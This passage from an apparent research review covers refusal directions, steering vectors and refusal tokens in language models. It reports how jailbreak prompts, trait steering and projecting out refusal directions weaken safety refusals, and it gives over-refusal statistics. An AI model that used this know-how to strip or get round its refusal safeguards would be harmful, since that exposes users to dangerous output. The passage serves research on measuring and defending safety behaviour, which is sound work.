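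These studies measured whether the model answered, not whether its answers were true. *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (Frank, 2026) checked accuracy in four smaller models after removing a direction for politically sensitive topics. Three gave mostly accurate or partly accurate answers. Qwen3-8B invented facts, and 39% of its answers described the wrong event, such as Pearl Harbor instead of Tiananmen. Frank subtracted 2 to 20 times the activation's component along the direction, which pushes that component far past zero and may explain some of the errors. But subtracting a safety direction in the same way produced no wrong events, so the political direction in this model probably also encodes knowledge of the topic.

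Frank's measurements offer some support for treating the two kinds of refusal separately. In four of five models, the political direction was almost perpendicular to the direction for harmful requests. In the fifth, GLM-4-9B, the cosine similarity at an early layer was 0.93 with one set of political prompts and 0.16 with a broader set. The similarity between the two directions can therefore depend on the prompts used to compute them.

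### Over-refusal may need several directions

Wang and colleagues use one vector for all false refusals. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, question whether one vector is enough. They asked models to do ordinary tasks, such as translation or sentiment analysis, on text that sounded dangerous. In Llama 3.1 8B, the activations grouped mainly by task. Within each group, the wrongly refused prompts were a short distance from the prompts that the model answered, in a direction that differed between tasks.

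Maskey and colleagues measured how much of a set of refusal directions the best single direction could capture. In Llama, it captured 80% for harmful requests and 47% for over-refusals. The gap was much smaller in Qwen 2.5 7B (79% and 75%) and Gemma 3 4B (74% and 67%). One direction therefore captures refusals of harmful requests fairly well in all three models, but the evidence that over-refusal needs several directions comes mostly from Llama.

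Projecting out the ordinary refusal direction in Llama reduced over-refusals from 55% to 25% and refusals of harmful requests from 65% to 20%. A method with a separate correction for each task eliminated the over-refusals, but refusals of harmful requests still fell to 30%, which would be too large a drop for most products. Neither test used Wang and colleagues' perpendicular vector, so the results do not show that it would fail, but they suggest why a vector from OR-Bench-Hard helped so little on OKTest.

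The sample was also small, with 48 over-refusals in the main experiment. Some of them are open to debate, such as refusing to translate a question about making a poisonous gas. A developer who considers that refusal correct would compute a different direction.

The perpendicular step shortens the vector more when the two refusal directions are more similar. In Gemma 3 4B, the over-refusal and harmful-refusal directions had a cosine similarity of 0.90, so subtracting the overlap would leave a vector with √(1 − 0.90²), or 44%, of its original length. Errors in the two averages would then make up a larger share of the vector.

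### Weaker resistance to disguised requests

Wang and colleagues tested safety on plainly worded harmful requests. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, added a harder test by putting 25 known jailbreak prompts in front of 100 harmful requests. They compared five ways of reducing over-refusal, including Wang and colleagues' method, in four models. The table shows the results for that method. A classifier judged which responses were safe.

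| Model | OR-Bench-Hard answered: before | After | Safe responses to plain harmful requests: before | After | Safe responses to disguised requests: before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 100% | 97% | 94% | 55% | 30% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 52% | 87% | 88% | 93% | 60% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64% | 92% | 95% | 96% | 92% | 83% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 35% | 55% | 92% | 96% | 60% | 50% |

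With Wang and colleagues' method, safety on disguised requests fell in every model, although the method looks safe when judged by plain requests alone and general ability was mostly unaffected. Safety on disguised requests also fell with all four of the other methods, by 5 to 30 points, even though the training examples included refusals of harmful requests. Wang and colleagues' method generally had one of the better balances between usefulness and safety.

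Goyal and Daumé traced the problem to the activations of disguised requests. In Qwen 2.5 7B, a jailbreak prompt moved the activations of harmful requests close to those of harmless ones, so a change that makes the model answer harmless prompts also affects the disguised requests. In the two-number example, a disguised harmful request at (3, 4) would have the same activations as the harmless prompt there, so the perpendicular vector would make the model answer both. Including known jailbreaks when fitting the vector might help, but it might not protect against new ones.

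Audio language models show a similar trade-off. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), steering somewhat reduced over-refusal but could also reduce refusals of harmful requests.

### Vectors for other behaviours also affect refusal

Steering vectors for traits unrelated to safety can accidentally overlap with the refusal direction. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested vectors for traits such as sycophancy and openness in six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Depending on the trait and the model, steering raised the success rate of simple attacks by as much as 57 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 50.

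The cosine similarity between a trait's vector and the refusal direction was a good guide to the vector's effect, unlike the trait's name. In five of the six models, this similarity explained at least 85% of the variation in how strongly the vectors affected one type of attack. The relationship was absent in the smallest model, Qwen 2.5 3B. Vectors pointing away from refusal made attacks more successful. A vector pointing towards refusal also made the Qwen models refuse more harmless requests.

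Making each trait vector perpendicular to the refusal direction, as Wang and colleagues do with the false-refusal vector, typically reduced the change in attack success by only 15% to 25%. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers rebuild the part that was removed. Either would also limit the protection this step gives in Wang and colleagues' method.

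*Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?* (Li and Kasneci, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same researchers, got much better results by learning which direction to remove from the trait vector. They searched for a direction whose removal restored refusals of harmful requests while limiting both the loss of the trait and any rise in over-refusal. In Qwen 2.5 14B, trait steering raised the average attack success rate from 9% to 27%. Removing the ordinary refusal direction from the vector lowered it to 19%, and removing the learned direction lowered it to 7.5%.

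The repaired vectors also resisted three kinds of attack that the search had not used, and they kept most of their intended effect. The search needed its limit on over-refusal, because without it one Llama vector raised false refusals by 13 points. Li and Kasneci have not applied their search to a false-refusal vector. It would be harder to use there, because the trait that vector steers is itself a kind of refusal.

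### Keeping the two directions apart after an update

Wang and colleagues' method depends on the angle between two directions, and fine-tuning could move either. They computed new vectors for each model and did not test old ones on an updated checkpoint, but geometry limits part of the risk. If the true-refusal direction rotates by 20 degrees, the old w′ can have a cosine similarity of up to 0.34 with it. For an activation lying along the new direction, projecting out w′ would then reduce the component in that direction by up to 0.34², or 12%. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the reduction could reach 50%. A small rotation should therefore do little harm to refusals of harmful requests, unless many of those requests are already close to the refusal boundary.

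Recomputing both vectors takes only a few hundred prompts, but the pseudo-harmful ones must be prompts the new checkpoint still refuses. The developer would also have to repeat the tests with disguised requests, since plain ones can fail to reveal the damage. Another option is to separate the two kinds of refusal during training. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that keeps training updates perpendicular to a refusal subspace. The method reduced over-refusal most when combined with contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent different kinds of example differently.

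An update can also change the form of an unwanted refusal. Frank found that Qwen3-8B, released in April 2025, refused four of 16 politically sensitive prompts in Chinese. Two Qwen3.5 models released in February 2026 refused none, but an automated judge gave their answers the highest possible score for following the government's account. A developer who counted only explicit refusals would conclude that none remained, but García-Ferrero and colleagues' judge would still count many of those answers as refusals.

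## Refusal tokens, and the directions they create

Most of the methods so far start from a finished model and look for a direction that controls refusal. Jain and colleagues instead add the control during training, by fine-tuning the model to begin each refusal with a special refusal token and each answer with a respond token. When running the model, the developer sets how probable the refusal token must be before the model writes it. The rest of the response usually matches the token it begins with.

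This method doesn't need a refusal direction or change the activations. It depends on the link that fine-tuning creates between the token and the answer, and later training could weaken that link. Token training also seems to give each kind of refusal its own direction, and another group has used those directions for steering.

### How the threshold works

During fine-tuning, a model learns to predict each token from the ones before it. With a special token at the front of every response, it learns which token suits the prompt and also what kind of text follows each token. When a new prompt arrives, the model computes a probability for every possible first token, and the developer applies a rule:

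write the refusal token if p(refusal token | prompt) > T; otherwise write the respond token

The model then continues from whichever token the rule picked. If the refusal token has a probability of 0.3, the model answers when the threshold T is 0.5 and refuses when T is 0.2. Changing T doesn't change the weights, so a children's app and a security company could use the same model with different thresholds.

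Ordinary chat models behave similarly without special tokens. According to *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability* (2025), safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens, which then trigger the rest of the refusal. But those opening words vary with the prompt and the model, so Arditi and colleagues needed a list of typical openings for each model. A refusal token replaces the list with one fixed symbol.

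It also reduces the compute needed to compare thresholds. As *Do Stop Me Now* (2025) points out, a developer can run each test prompt through the model once, store the probability of the refusal token, and compare it with as many values of T as needed. The developer doesn't have to generate full responses, provided that the model's responses match the token.

Although the developer never measures a direction, the model's last step uses one. It scores each possible token by taking the dot product of the final activation h with a vector for that token. If only the refusal token (vector u_R) and the respond token (vector u_A) have any real chance of coming first, then

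p(refusal token) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), where s = (u_R − u_A)·h

Comparing the probability with T is therefore the same as comparing the activation's position along u_R − u_A with a fixed number. That number is 0 when T is 0.5 and about −2.2 when T is 0.1. Fine-tuning fits the two vectors and the activations to each other, so the developer doesn't have to find the direction. But an update that shifts the activations or the vectors can make the old T too strict or too lenient, as with CAST's threshold.

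### Results on CoCoNot

Jain and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and tested it on CoCoNot's 1,379 test queries, of which the model should refuse 1,000 and answer 379. CoCoNot has five categories of request to refuse:

- unsafe requests
- incomplete requests, such as questions with a false premise
- indeterminate requests, which have no settled answer
- unsupported requests, which need abilities the model lacks
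- "Humanizing" requests, which treat the model as a person

Training with one refusal token raised F1 from 0.918 to 0.940. Most of the test queries call for a refusal, so a model that refused every query would already score 0.84.

The researchers also trained a version with a separate refusal token for each category, which lets a developer be strict about one kind of request and relaxed about another. Setting T to 0.1 for two of the categories raised its F1 from 0.935 to 0.946, which equals roughly 20 more correct refusals among the 1,000, and left false refusals almost unchanged. With one shared token at the same threshold, the false refusal rate was 0.228, or about 86 of the 379 queries the model should answer. So the main advantage of category tokens is that a developer can lower the threshold only where this does little harm.

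The training data also included contrast examples, which are acceptable queries that closely resemble ones the model should refuse, each paired with a normal answer and the respond token. If the training data contained only plainly harmful requests and everyday ones, the model could choose the right token based on words such as "kill". It would then give a high refusal probability to a question about killing a Python process, and lowering T would add many such refusals. Contrast examples make the probability depend on finer differences. CAST's grid search had no such examples, which may partly explain why CAST refused so many harmless look-alikes in PatchBench.

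Category control failed for the "Humanizing" requests, which might ask about the model's childhood or feelings. This may be because refusals are hard to distinguish from answers in this category. A model can say that it has no childhood and then help anyway, and two judges could label that response differently. These refusals also tend to use different words from other refusals. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), a study of Gemma 2 9B, counts phrases such as "as an AI" separately from those that cite danger or illegality.

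### How closely the answer follows the token

Jain and colleagues counted how often the response matched the token at its start:

| First token | Model refused | Model answered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refusal token | 1,019 | 29 |
| Respond token | 46 | 277 |

The model refused 97% of the time after a refusal token and answered 86% of the time after a respond token. In the 46 cases where it refused after a respond token, something other than the token must have caused the refusal, so a high threshold cannot prevent every refusal.

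These counts alone do not prove that the token causes the response. The prompt influences both, so they could agree often even if the first token had no effect on the rest of the response. The threshold results are better evidence, because T directly affects only the choice of first token, and changing it changed how well the model refused.

Close agreement also doesn't mean that the token was right. The table contains 1,065 refusals, but only 1,000 of the test queries call for one, so at least 65 of the refusals were mistakes.

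The refusal token's probability is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of the prompts where it is 0.3 should be refused. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and the actual share of prompts that should be refused. If the token is well calibrated, a developer could choose T by deciding how many false refusals to accept, without testing a range of values.

The category results suggest that the refusal probabilities were too low for at least two categories. When a model starts refusing more prompts, F1 rises only if the share of new refusals that are correct exceeds half the current F1, or about 47% here. The actual share was probably much higher, since false refusals hardly changed. Yet many of the newly refused prompts must have had refusal probabilities not far above 0.1, or the model would have refused them already.

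Splitting refusal among several tokens can cause this by itself. Suppose the respond token has a probability of 0.4 and two refusal tokens have 0.35 and 0.25. A model that writes the most likely token will answer, even though the combined probability of refusing is 0.6. Lowering the threshold for either refusal category corrects the mistake. A threshold chosen for one shared token is therefore not suitable for category tokens, even with the same base model and training data.

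### Steering with the category directions

A model with category tokens has to choose a kind of refusal before it writes anything else, so its activations at that point must contain information about the category. In *From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control*, Alagharu, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked for this information in a version of Llama 3 8B trained with category tokens and contrast data. They found a separable direction for each category in the residual stream and turned these directions into steering vectors.

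To extract the vectors, they placed a category's token after each prompt and recorded the activation at that token. By that point, the model has processed both the request and a label for the kind of refusal due. The usual difference-in-means method sorts prompts by whether they are harmful and gives the model no such label.

The directions are separable partly because the prompts end in different category tokens. The residual stream at any position starts with the vector for the token there, so these prompts would differ at the first layer even if the model did nothing with the categories. Steering along the directions changes refusals, which is stronger evidence that they matter. Training with refusal tokens may also sharpen distinctions that were already there, since Joad and colleagues found different directions for different kinds of refusal in ordinary models.

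The first of two steering methods combines the category vectors with a linear probe for harmful prompts, which decides which way to steer:

h′ = h + αv if the probe classes the prompt as harmful

h′ = h − αv if it classes the prompt as harmless

Here v is the category's vector. Unlike basic CAST, this method can also correct a refusal the model would otherwise make. Steering in both directions can reduce over-refusal and missed refusals with one set of vectors.

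However, the probe's mistakes matter more than CAST's. Suppose a harmful prompt's activation is at position 2 along v and α is 5. If the probe classifies the prompt correctly, steering moves the activation to 7. If it doesn't, steering moves the activation to −3, and the model may answer a request it would have refused without steering. When CAST misses a harmful prompt, it leaves the activation at 2. Disguised requests are the most likely to cause these mistakes, because the disguise can make a harmful prompt look harmless inside the model, as Goyal and Daumé found in Qwen 2.5 7B.

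### Combining the categories in one operation

Alagharu and colleagues' second method learns one operation that mixes all the categories. It first adjusts the category directions in two ways.

Whitening rescales the activation space so that activations vary equally in every direction. It divides by the square root of the variance along each axis, whereas García-Ferrero and colleagues made a similar correction by dividing by the variance itself. In the earlier example with variances of 9 and 1, whitening turns (3, 3) into (1, 3).

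The second adjustment makes the directions perpendicular and gives each a length of one. Suppose two categories have the directions (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6). Adding the second also moves the activation 0.8 along the first, so a developer can't adjust the two categories independently. Removing the overlap from the second direction leaves (0, 0.6), which becomes (0, 1) when scaled to length one. This new direction no longer represents the second category alone, but combining it with (1, 0) can still produce any combination of the two original directions.

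The method then computes a push from z, the list of numbers that represents the activation:

push = U(Vᵀz)

Each column of V measures z along one direction, and the matching column of U is the vector to add for each unit measured. Suppose each matrix has a single column, (0.6, 0.8) in V and (0, 0.5) in U. For z = (2, 1), the measurement is 2, so the vector to add is (0, 1). With more columns, each pair gives one such vector, and the total to add is their sum.

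As in AlphaSteer, the push depends on the activation, but the operation is "low-rank", meaning that U and V have only a few columns. For an activation of 4,096 numbers, U and V with five columns each would have 40,960 entries in total, compared with almost 17 million in one of AlphaSteer's full matrices. Having fewer entries reduces the risk of overfitting but also limits how many distinctions the operation can make.

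AlphaSteer's matrix has an exact formula, while Alagharu and colleagues train U and V to produce the right refusals and to keep the steered model's predictions close to the original's. They measure this closeness by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Keeping the predictions close discourages side effects but does not rule them out, especially on prompts unlike the training ones.

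On several safety benchmarks, both methods raised refusals of harmful prompts and reduced refusals of harmless ones. Many of the vectors in earlier sections improved one rate but worsened the other. However, the starting model had already learned to sort refusals by category, so the results do not show that the same procedure would work as well on a chat model without such training.

### Reported transfer to other variants

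Alagharu and colleagues also report that the low-rank operation works on other variants of the same architecture without further training. Of the steering methods described so far, this is the first reported to have been tested on models other than the one it was fitted to.

Models with the same architecture have the same number of layers and the same activation size, so the old operation fits without any conversion. That does not guarantee that its directions have kept their meaning. Two chat models fine-tuned from one base model usually share much of their internal structure, whereas two models with the same shape but separate pretraining may share very little. The result is therefore most relevant to a developer who keeps the base model and changes the fine-tuning. (Moving a direction between different models is a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

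The reported transfer covers the low-rank operation but not the probe and its threshold. Shire and Kim found with other probes that an update can multiply false alarms while barely changing how well a probe ranks prompts. In the two-way method, those false alarms could cause harmless prompts to be steered towards refusal.

A model that has never trained on a refusal token hasn't learned to connect it with refusing, so thresholding the token would be useless. Directions learned with the help of the tokens could still work on that model if it represents refusal in a similar way. A developer might therefore train one checkpoint with category tokens to find good directions, then use them on related checkpoints without the tokens.

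### Tokens that can appear later in a response

A refusal token at the start of a response can depend only on the prompt. If the model writes the respond token and its answer then turns harmful, the threshold rule does not detect it. Later methods let a special token appear at other points.

Xhonneux, Dobre and colleagues (2025), in *A generative approach to LLM harmfulness detection with special red flag tokens*, trained three small models to produce a "red flag" token when a harmful answer is under way or about to begin. The provider monitors the token's probability throughout the answer and blocks the answer if the probability gets too high. Because the token marks harm rather than refusal, the model does not have to learn a different answer. The training penalises changes both in what the model writes after the flag and in how it responds in harmless conversations.

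The flag caught nearly all harmful answers in two realistic kinds of attack, including one in which the attacker writes the start of the model's answer. It also worked when the harmful request came after several harmless turns, although every training conversation had only one turn. The model's scores on general tests hardly changed.

The thresholds were 0.001 for Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-3.5 and 0.01 for Mistral 7B v0.3, at least ten times lower than the T of 0.1 that worked for two of Jain and colleagues' categories. The numbers are not directly comparable because the two kinds of token serve different purposes, but even within this study a single threshold did not suit all three models. As an alternative to a threshold, Xhonneux and colleagues also describe adding a constant to the token's score before the model computes probabilities. With only two possible tokens, the two methods are equivalent.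 For example, adding 2.2 to the refusal token's score and choosing the likelier token has the same effect as setting T to 0.1.

*A2D* (2025) adapts the idea to diffusion language models, which can fill in the tokens of a text in any order, so a refusal marker won't necessarily come first. The paper compares several tokens as the marker, including an unused symbol, the common word "the" and the rarer word "claim". The ordinary end-of-text token worked best, giving strong protection while keeping general performance stable. An existing token can therefore serve as the marker if its usual meaning fits.

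In *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a model can write an abstention token partway through its reasoning, which stops the response and triggers a refusal or a referral elsewhere. The developer controls how readily this happens by setting a reward for stopping. Stopping is the better choice when the expected reward for continuing is lower than this reward. The main purpose is to abandon reasoning that is unlikely to succeed, but the same mechanism would let a model switch to a refusal after starting to answer.

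### Whether the link survives further training

For refusal tokens to keep working after a model is updated, the prompt must still lead to the right token, and the token must still lead to the matching kind of response. No one appears to have published measurements of both after fine-tuning a model with Jain and colleagues' tokens on other data or training it on people's preferences.

The closest evidence comes from *Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025), which trained models with 1.7 billion parameters and marked harmful passages by inserting a special tag at random points, making up 5% of each passage's length. When the model writes, a search procedure considers several possible continuations, discards the half in which the tag is most likely to come next, and chooses the most probable of the rest. Because the search compares continuations with each other, it has no fixed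 threshold that could become outdated if the tag's probability fell everywhere.

After safety training, all the models gave almost no harmful answers to the test requests. Maini and colleagues then fine-tuned them on GSM8K's maths problems and tested safety again. About 30% of attacks succeeded when the tag had been taught only during the earlier fine-tuning, compared with about 8% when it had been taught from pretraining onwards. They conclude that associations taught only in fine-tuning are brittle, and they name Jain and colleagues' method as an example of that approach.

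The comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of teaching the tag early. The 8% model also seems to have had other safety data in its pretraining, including rewritten versions of harmful web pages, examples of refusals and lessons on why some content is harmful. The next table compares each tagged model with the untagged model that had similar pretraining. All figures are attack success rates after the maths fine-tuning.

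| Pretraining data | Without the tag | With the tag |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web data | 38.8% | About 30%, tag taught in fine-tuning |
| Web data plus the other safety data | 20.0% | About 8%, tag taught in pretraining |

On this reading, the late tag lowered attack success by about 9 percentage points and the early tag by about 12. The early tag still had a much larger proportional effect, removing over half of the remaining successes, while the late tag removed about a quarter. But much of the gap between 30% and 8% comes from the other data. In addition, Maini and colleagues' tag marks harmful content rather than refusals, and they measured harmful answers, not whether the tag still appeared in the right places. The experiment therefore shows that harmless fine-tuning can undo much of the protection in a model with such a tag, but not which part of the link failed.

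Xhonneux and colleagues tried to repair a Llama 3.2 3B model after further fine-tuning had weakened its safeguards. They stored the red flag training as a small set of weights and added these to the model. The flag again separated harmful answers from harmless ones fairly well. A version adapted from Jain and colleagues' method, which always puts the flag at the start of the response, did clearly worse, and adding its stored weights several times did not help. On models without the extra fine-tuning, the two versions had performed almost equally.

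A signal at a single fixed position may therefore be more fragile than one the model learns to give at many points. But the test restored the link after the damage, so it does not show how much of the original would have survived. The fixed-position version also placed its token before harmful answers, whereas Jain and colleagues place theirs before refusals.

Some of the risk depends on how the developer prepares the new training data. If the new examples leave out the special tokens, the model learns to begin with ordinary words. If the probability of the refusal token falls to 0.02 and that of the respond token to 0.03, a threshold of 0.1 would never produce a refusal token. The refusal token's share of their combined probability would be 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4, so the model might still be ranking prompts correctly. Adding the tokens to all later training data avoids this problem, but someone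 has to label every new response as a refusal or an answer.

Preference training can affect the token differently. One common method, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and raises the probability of the better response relative to the worse one. If both responses, A and B, begin with the same token t, its contribution cancels:

[log p(t) + log p(A | t)] − [log p(t) + log p(B | t)] = log p(A | t) − log p(B | t)

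Such pairs directly train only what comes after the token, but the choice of token can still drift because the model uses the same weights for both. If the better response begins with the refusal token and the worse one with the respond token, the pair trains the choice directly. If nearly all the better responses in a preference set are helpful answers, training on it could therefore lower the refusal token's probability across many prompts, and the developer would need a lower T to get the same refusals.

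Repeating Jain and colleagues' four counts on the new checkpoint would reveal a mismatch between tokens and responses, but the two could still mostly agree even if the token no longer influenced the response. A better check is to run each prompt twice, once with each token forced at the start of the response, and compare the refusal rates. If the rates are nearly the same, the threshold no longer controls refusals, even if the model still refuses the right requests.

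## How many refusal directions a model has

All the steering methods described so far rely on a direction that controls refusal, but researchers have computed that direction in many ways. If the results all approximate the same direction, an update that rotated it would weaken every method. But if a model has several refusal directions, some methods could keep working after an update that broke others.

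Recent studies have found many directions that can make a model refuse. Some are far apart in angle but have much the same effect when added, apparently because they act on the same later parts of the model. Their effects differ more when they are projected out.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Joad and colleagues computed a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Each direction was the difference in means between 32 prompts that the model should refuse and 32 harmless ones. Ten of the eleven directions used the same pool of harmless prompts, so the differences among those ten come from the prompts that the model should refuse.

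In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. It was 0.92 for hate speech and crime, but only 0.13 for incomplete requests and WildGuard's harmful prompts. Recomputing a direction from new prompts of the same kind gave an average similarity of at least 0.96, so small samples don't explain the differences. The directions formed two groups, one for unsafe or inappropriate requests and one for requests that the model lacks the ability or information to answer.

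The researchers then added each direction while the models answered 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, chosen so that an unsteered model should refuse half of each. In a separate test, they projected out a single safety direction and measured how many prompts of each kind the models still refused. In the table, "100 / 97" means the model refused 100% of harmful prompts and 97% of harmless ones.

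| Kind of refusal | Direction added: Gemma | Llama | Qwen | Still refused without the safety direction: Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treats the model as a person | 100 / 97 | 88 / 85 | 96 / 100 | 45% | 40% | 47% |
| Incomplete | 92 / 94 | 65 / 70 | 50 / 47 | 34% | 11% | 15% |
| Indeterminate | 96 / 93 | 97 / 93 | 97 / 90 | 45% | 49% | 28% |
| Unsupported | 98 / 97 | 92 / 90 | 97 / 100 | 45% | 38% | 28% |
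| Unsafe (CoCoNot) | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98 | 93 / 98 | 15% | 43% | 17% |
| Crime | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 0% | 11% | 4% |
| Hate speech | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 0% | 2% | 11% |
| Inappropriate topics | 100 / 100 | 99 / 98 | 97 / 99 | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| Unqualified advice | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 97 / 100 | 6% | 4% | 2% |
| Harmful (WildGuard) | 100 / 100 | 99 / 100 | 94 / 97 | 11% | 15% | 2% |
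| Over-refusal (XSTest) | 98 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 96 / 100 | 4% | 30% | 6% |

Adding almost any one of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything. The clearest exception is the direction for incomplete requests, which had no visible effect in Qwen. Joad and colleagues conclude that the directions work like a single control knob, and that adding any of them gives nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

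When a model refuses everything, differences between the directions can be missed. The Gemma figures are for a strength of 100. At a strength of 10, all eleven directions gave similar and much better results, with Gemma refusing 89% to 97% of harmful prompts and 20% to 29% of harmless ones. At 30, Gemma still refused 91% to 99% of harmful prompts, but its refusals of harmless ones ranged from 38% with three of the non-safety directions to 82% with the direction for unqualified advice. The directions therefore have broadly similar effects, but over-refusal rises faster with some than with others as the strength increases.

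Projecting out the safety direction almost eliminated refusals of the SORRY-Bench topics (crime, hate speech, inappropriate topics and unqualified advice). But Gemma still refused 34% to 45% of the prompts in the four non-safety categories, all of which it had refused before the projection. Something besides the safety direction must cause those refusals. The figures for Llama and Qwen are harder to interpret, because the researchers chose the prompts based on Gemma's refusals.

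The eleven directions were also poor substitutes for one another when projected out. In a shared test on Gemma, none of them stopped more than 14% of refusals, while a direction from a different selection of WildGuard prompts stopped 76%.

Adding a direction can make a model refuse even when projecting out that direction doesn't prevent refusals. Suppose again that a model refuses whenever an activation's two numbers add up to more than 4. The directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, but adding three times either one to a harmless prompt at (1, 1) raises the total from 2 to 5, so the model refuses. Projecting either one out of a harmful prompt at (5, 5) leaves a total of 5, so the model still refuses. A developer can also make up for a poorly aligned direction by adding more of it, but projecting out has no adjustable strength.

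### A shared core of features

To find out why such different directions act alike, Joad and colleagues looked for refusal features with sparse autoencoders. In Gemma, they ranked 16,384 features at each of three layers by how much more often each was active on refused harmful prompts than on answered harmless ones. They then compared the top 1,000 features for each kind of refusal. Most of these features appeared in every list, but some were specific to a style or subject, such as legal disclaimers. Adding the average direction of ten top features also raised refusals and over-refusals together.

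The shared core is probably smaller than they report. They count 878 to 893 features common to all eleven lists, depending on the layer, but in their own pairwise comparisons, two lists share only 731. A list of 1,000 may also include many rarely active features, which could inflate the overlap.

### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations. Their method starts with a random vector and adjusts it step by step so that adding it causes refusals, and projecting it out suppresses them but barely changes answers to harmless prompts.

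The third goal is to reduce side effects. Gemma 2 9B scored 61.1 on TruthfulQA without steering, 52.8 after projecting out the difference in means, and 56.7 after projecting out the optimised direction. Across seven models, the drop in score was about 40% smaller on average with the optimised direction. The difference in means is therefore convenient to use as a refusal direction, but it may not be the best one.

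Wollschläger and colleagues then looked for whole regions in which every direction controls refusal. Each region is a cone, built from N perpendicular vectors b₁ to b_N:

r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

In two dimensions, the cone generated by the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) is the quarter of the plane where neither coordinate is negative. The cone excludes negative multiples of its vectors because adding them could weaken refusal.

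The researchers found cones of up to five dimensions in models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families. They tested 256 directions sampled from each cone. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models, and performance in Gemma 2 2B dropped sharply beyond four dimensions. Larger models may support larger cones because their activations contain more numbers, leaving room for more distinct directions.

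### Why perpendicular directions can still interact

If two directions are perpendicular, projecting out one does not change an activation's position along the other at that layer. But it can change that position after the next layer, which computes its contribution from the changed activation. Suppose the next layer adds the first number of an activation to the second, so that (2, 1) becomes (2, 3). If a developer first projects out (1, 0), the activation becomes (0, 1), and the next layer leaves it unchanged. The second number is then 1 instead of 3, although the developer removed only the first.

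Wollschläger and colleagues found that in Gemma 2 2B, projecting out either of two perpendicular refusal directions reduced how strongly the other appeared in later layers. The perpendicular false-refusal vector described earlier has the same weakness.

The researchers therefore proposed a stricter test, called representational independence. Two directions pass if projecting out either one leaves the activation's cosine similarity with the other unchanged at every layer. The researchers found several refusal directions that nearly passed. Each new one was less effective than the last, but still better than a random direction. In Gemma 2 2B, projecting out several together suppressed more refusals than projecting out one, and projecting out four or more suppressed more than projecting out the difference-in-means direction.

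This is good evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism, but the researchers measured the directions' independence only at the last token of harmful prompts. They also trained all the directions towards the same target responses, so there may be other mechanisms that their search could not find.

### One dimension for safety, more than five for other refusals

In *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (October 2026), Wang, Miehling and colleagues ask how many directions a developer has to use at once to steer refusal. They define a behaviour's steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both cause and suppress it, beyond which more directions add little. They tested sets of one, two, three and five directions in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 3B.

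In both models, one direction was enough for refusals that come from safety training. Several methods of computing it gave different directions that worked about equally well.

This result is compatible with a five-dimensional cone, since a developer who could use any of five perpendicular directions still needs only one. Wang and colleagues count how many directions a developer needs at the same time, while Wollschläger and colleagues count how many perpendicular directions would each work alone.

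The second type, which Wang and colleagues call general refusal, was much harder to control. They computed its directions by contrasting refusals and helpful answers to the same harmless queries. They tried to suppress refusals, including those of a model instructed to refuse every request. In Llama, projecting out even five directions did not suppress them. In Qwen, doing so changed refusals but also made the text incoherent. Directions computed from safety refusals had little effect on refusals caused by the instruction.

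In these tests, the model mostly shows general refusal because it was instructed to, so suppressing it means making the model ignore that instruction. This may have little to do with how the model handles harmful requests. Wang and colleagues also measured activations at the end of the response, and these activations may reflect the text already written more than the decision to refuse. Five directions found this way were not enough, but another method might find a smaller set that works.

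Joad and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Some non-safety refusals remained after they projected out the safety direction, so one direction can be enough to control safety refusals without controlling every response that looks like a refusal.

### What a steering vector acts on

In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) traced how steering vectors change refusal in Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen 3 8B. They compared runs with and without steering and estimated how much of the effect passed through each connection between the model's attention and MLP blocks. About 10% of the connections from the steered layer onwards accounted for 85% of the effect. A set of connections like this is called a circuit.

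In Gemma and Llama, the researchers compared the difference-in-means vector with vectors from two kinds of training. The cosine similarities between the three vectors were 0.10 to 0.42, but their circuits overlapped by roughly 90% or more. A circuit found with one vector also carried most of the effect of the other two, while a random circuit twice the size carried less than 10%.

Steering could affect attention through the attention scores, which determine how much each token takes from each earlier token, or through the values, which are the information it takes. Cheng and colleagues froze each part at what it would have been without steering. Freezing the scores reduced the steering effect by 8.83% on average, while freezing the values reduced it by 64%. Keeping the steering vector from directly entering the MLP blocks reduced it by 45%. Steering therefore works mainly by changing the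 information that the model passes on, with little change in which tokens it comes from.

Most of a steering vector's effect also remained when Cheng and colleagues set about 85% of its entries to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama. They chose which entries to keep by estimating each one's influence on the output. The most influential entries overlapped between the three vectors far more than chance would predict.

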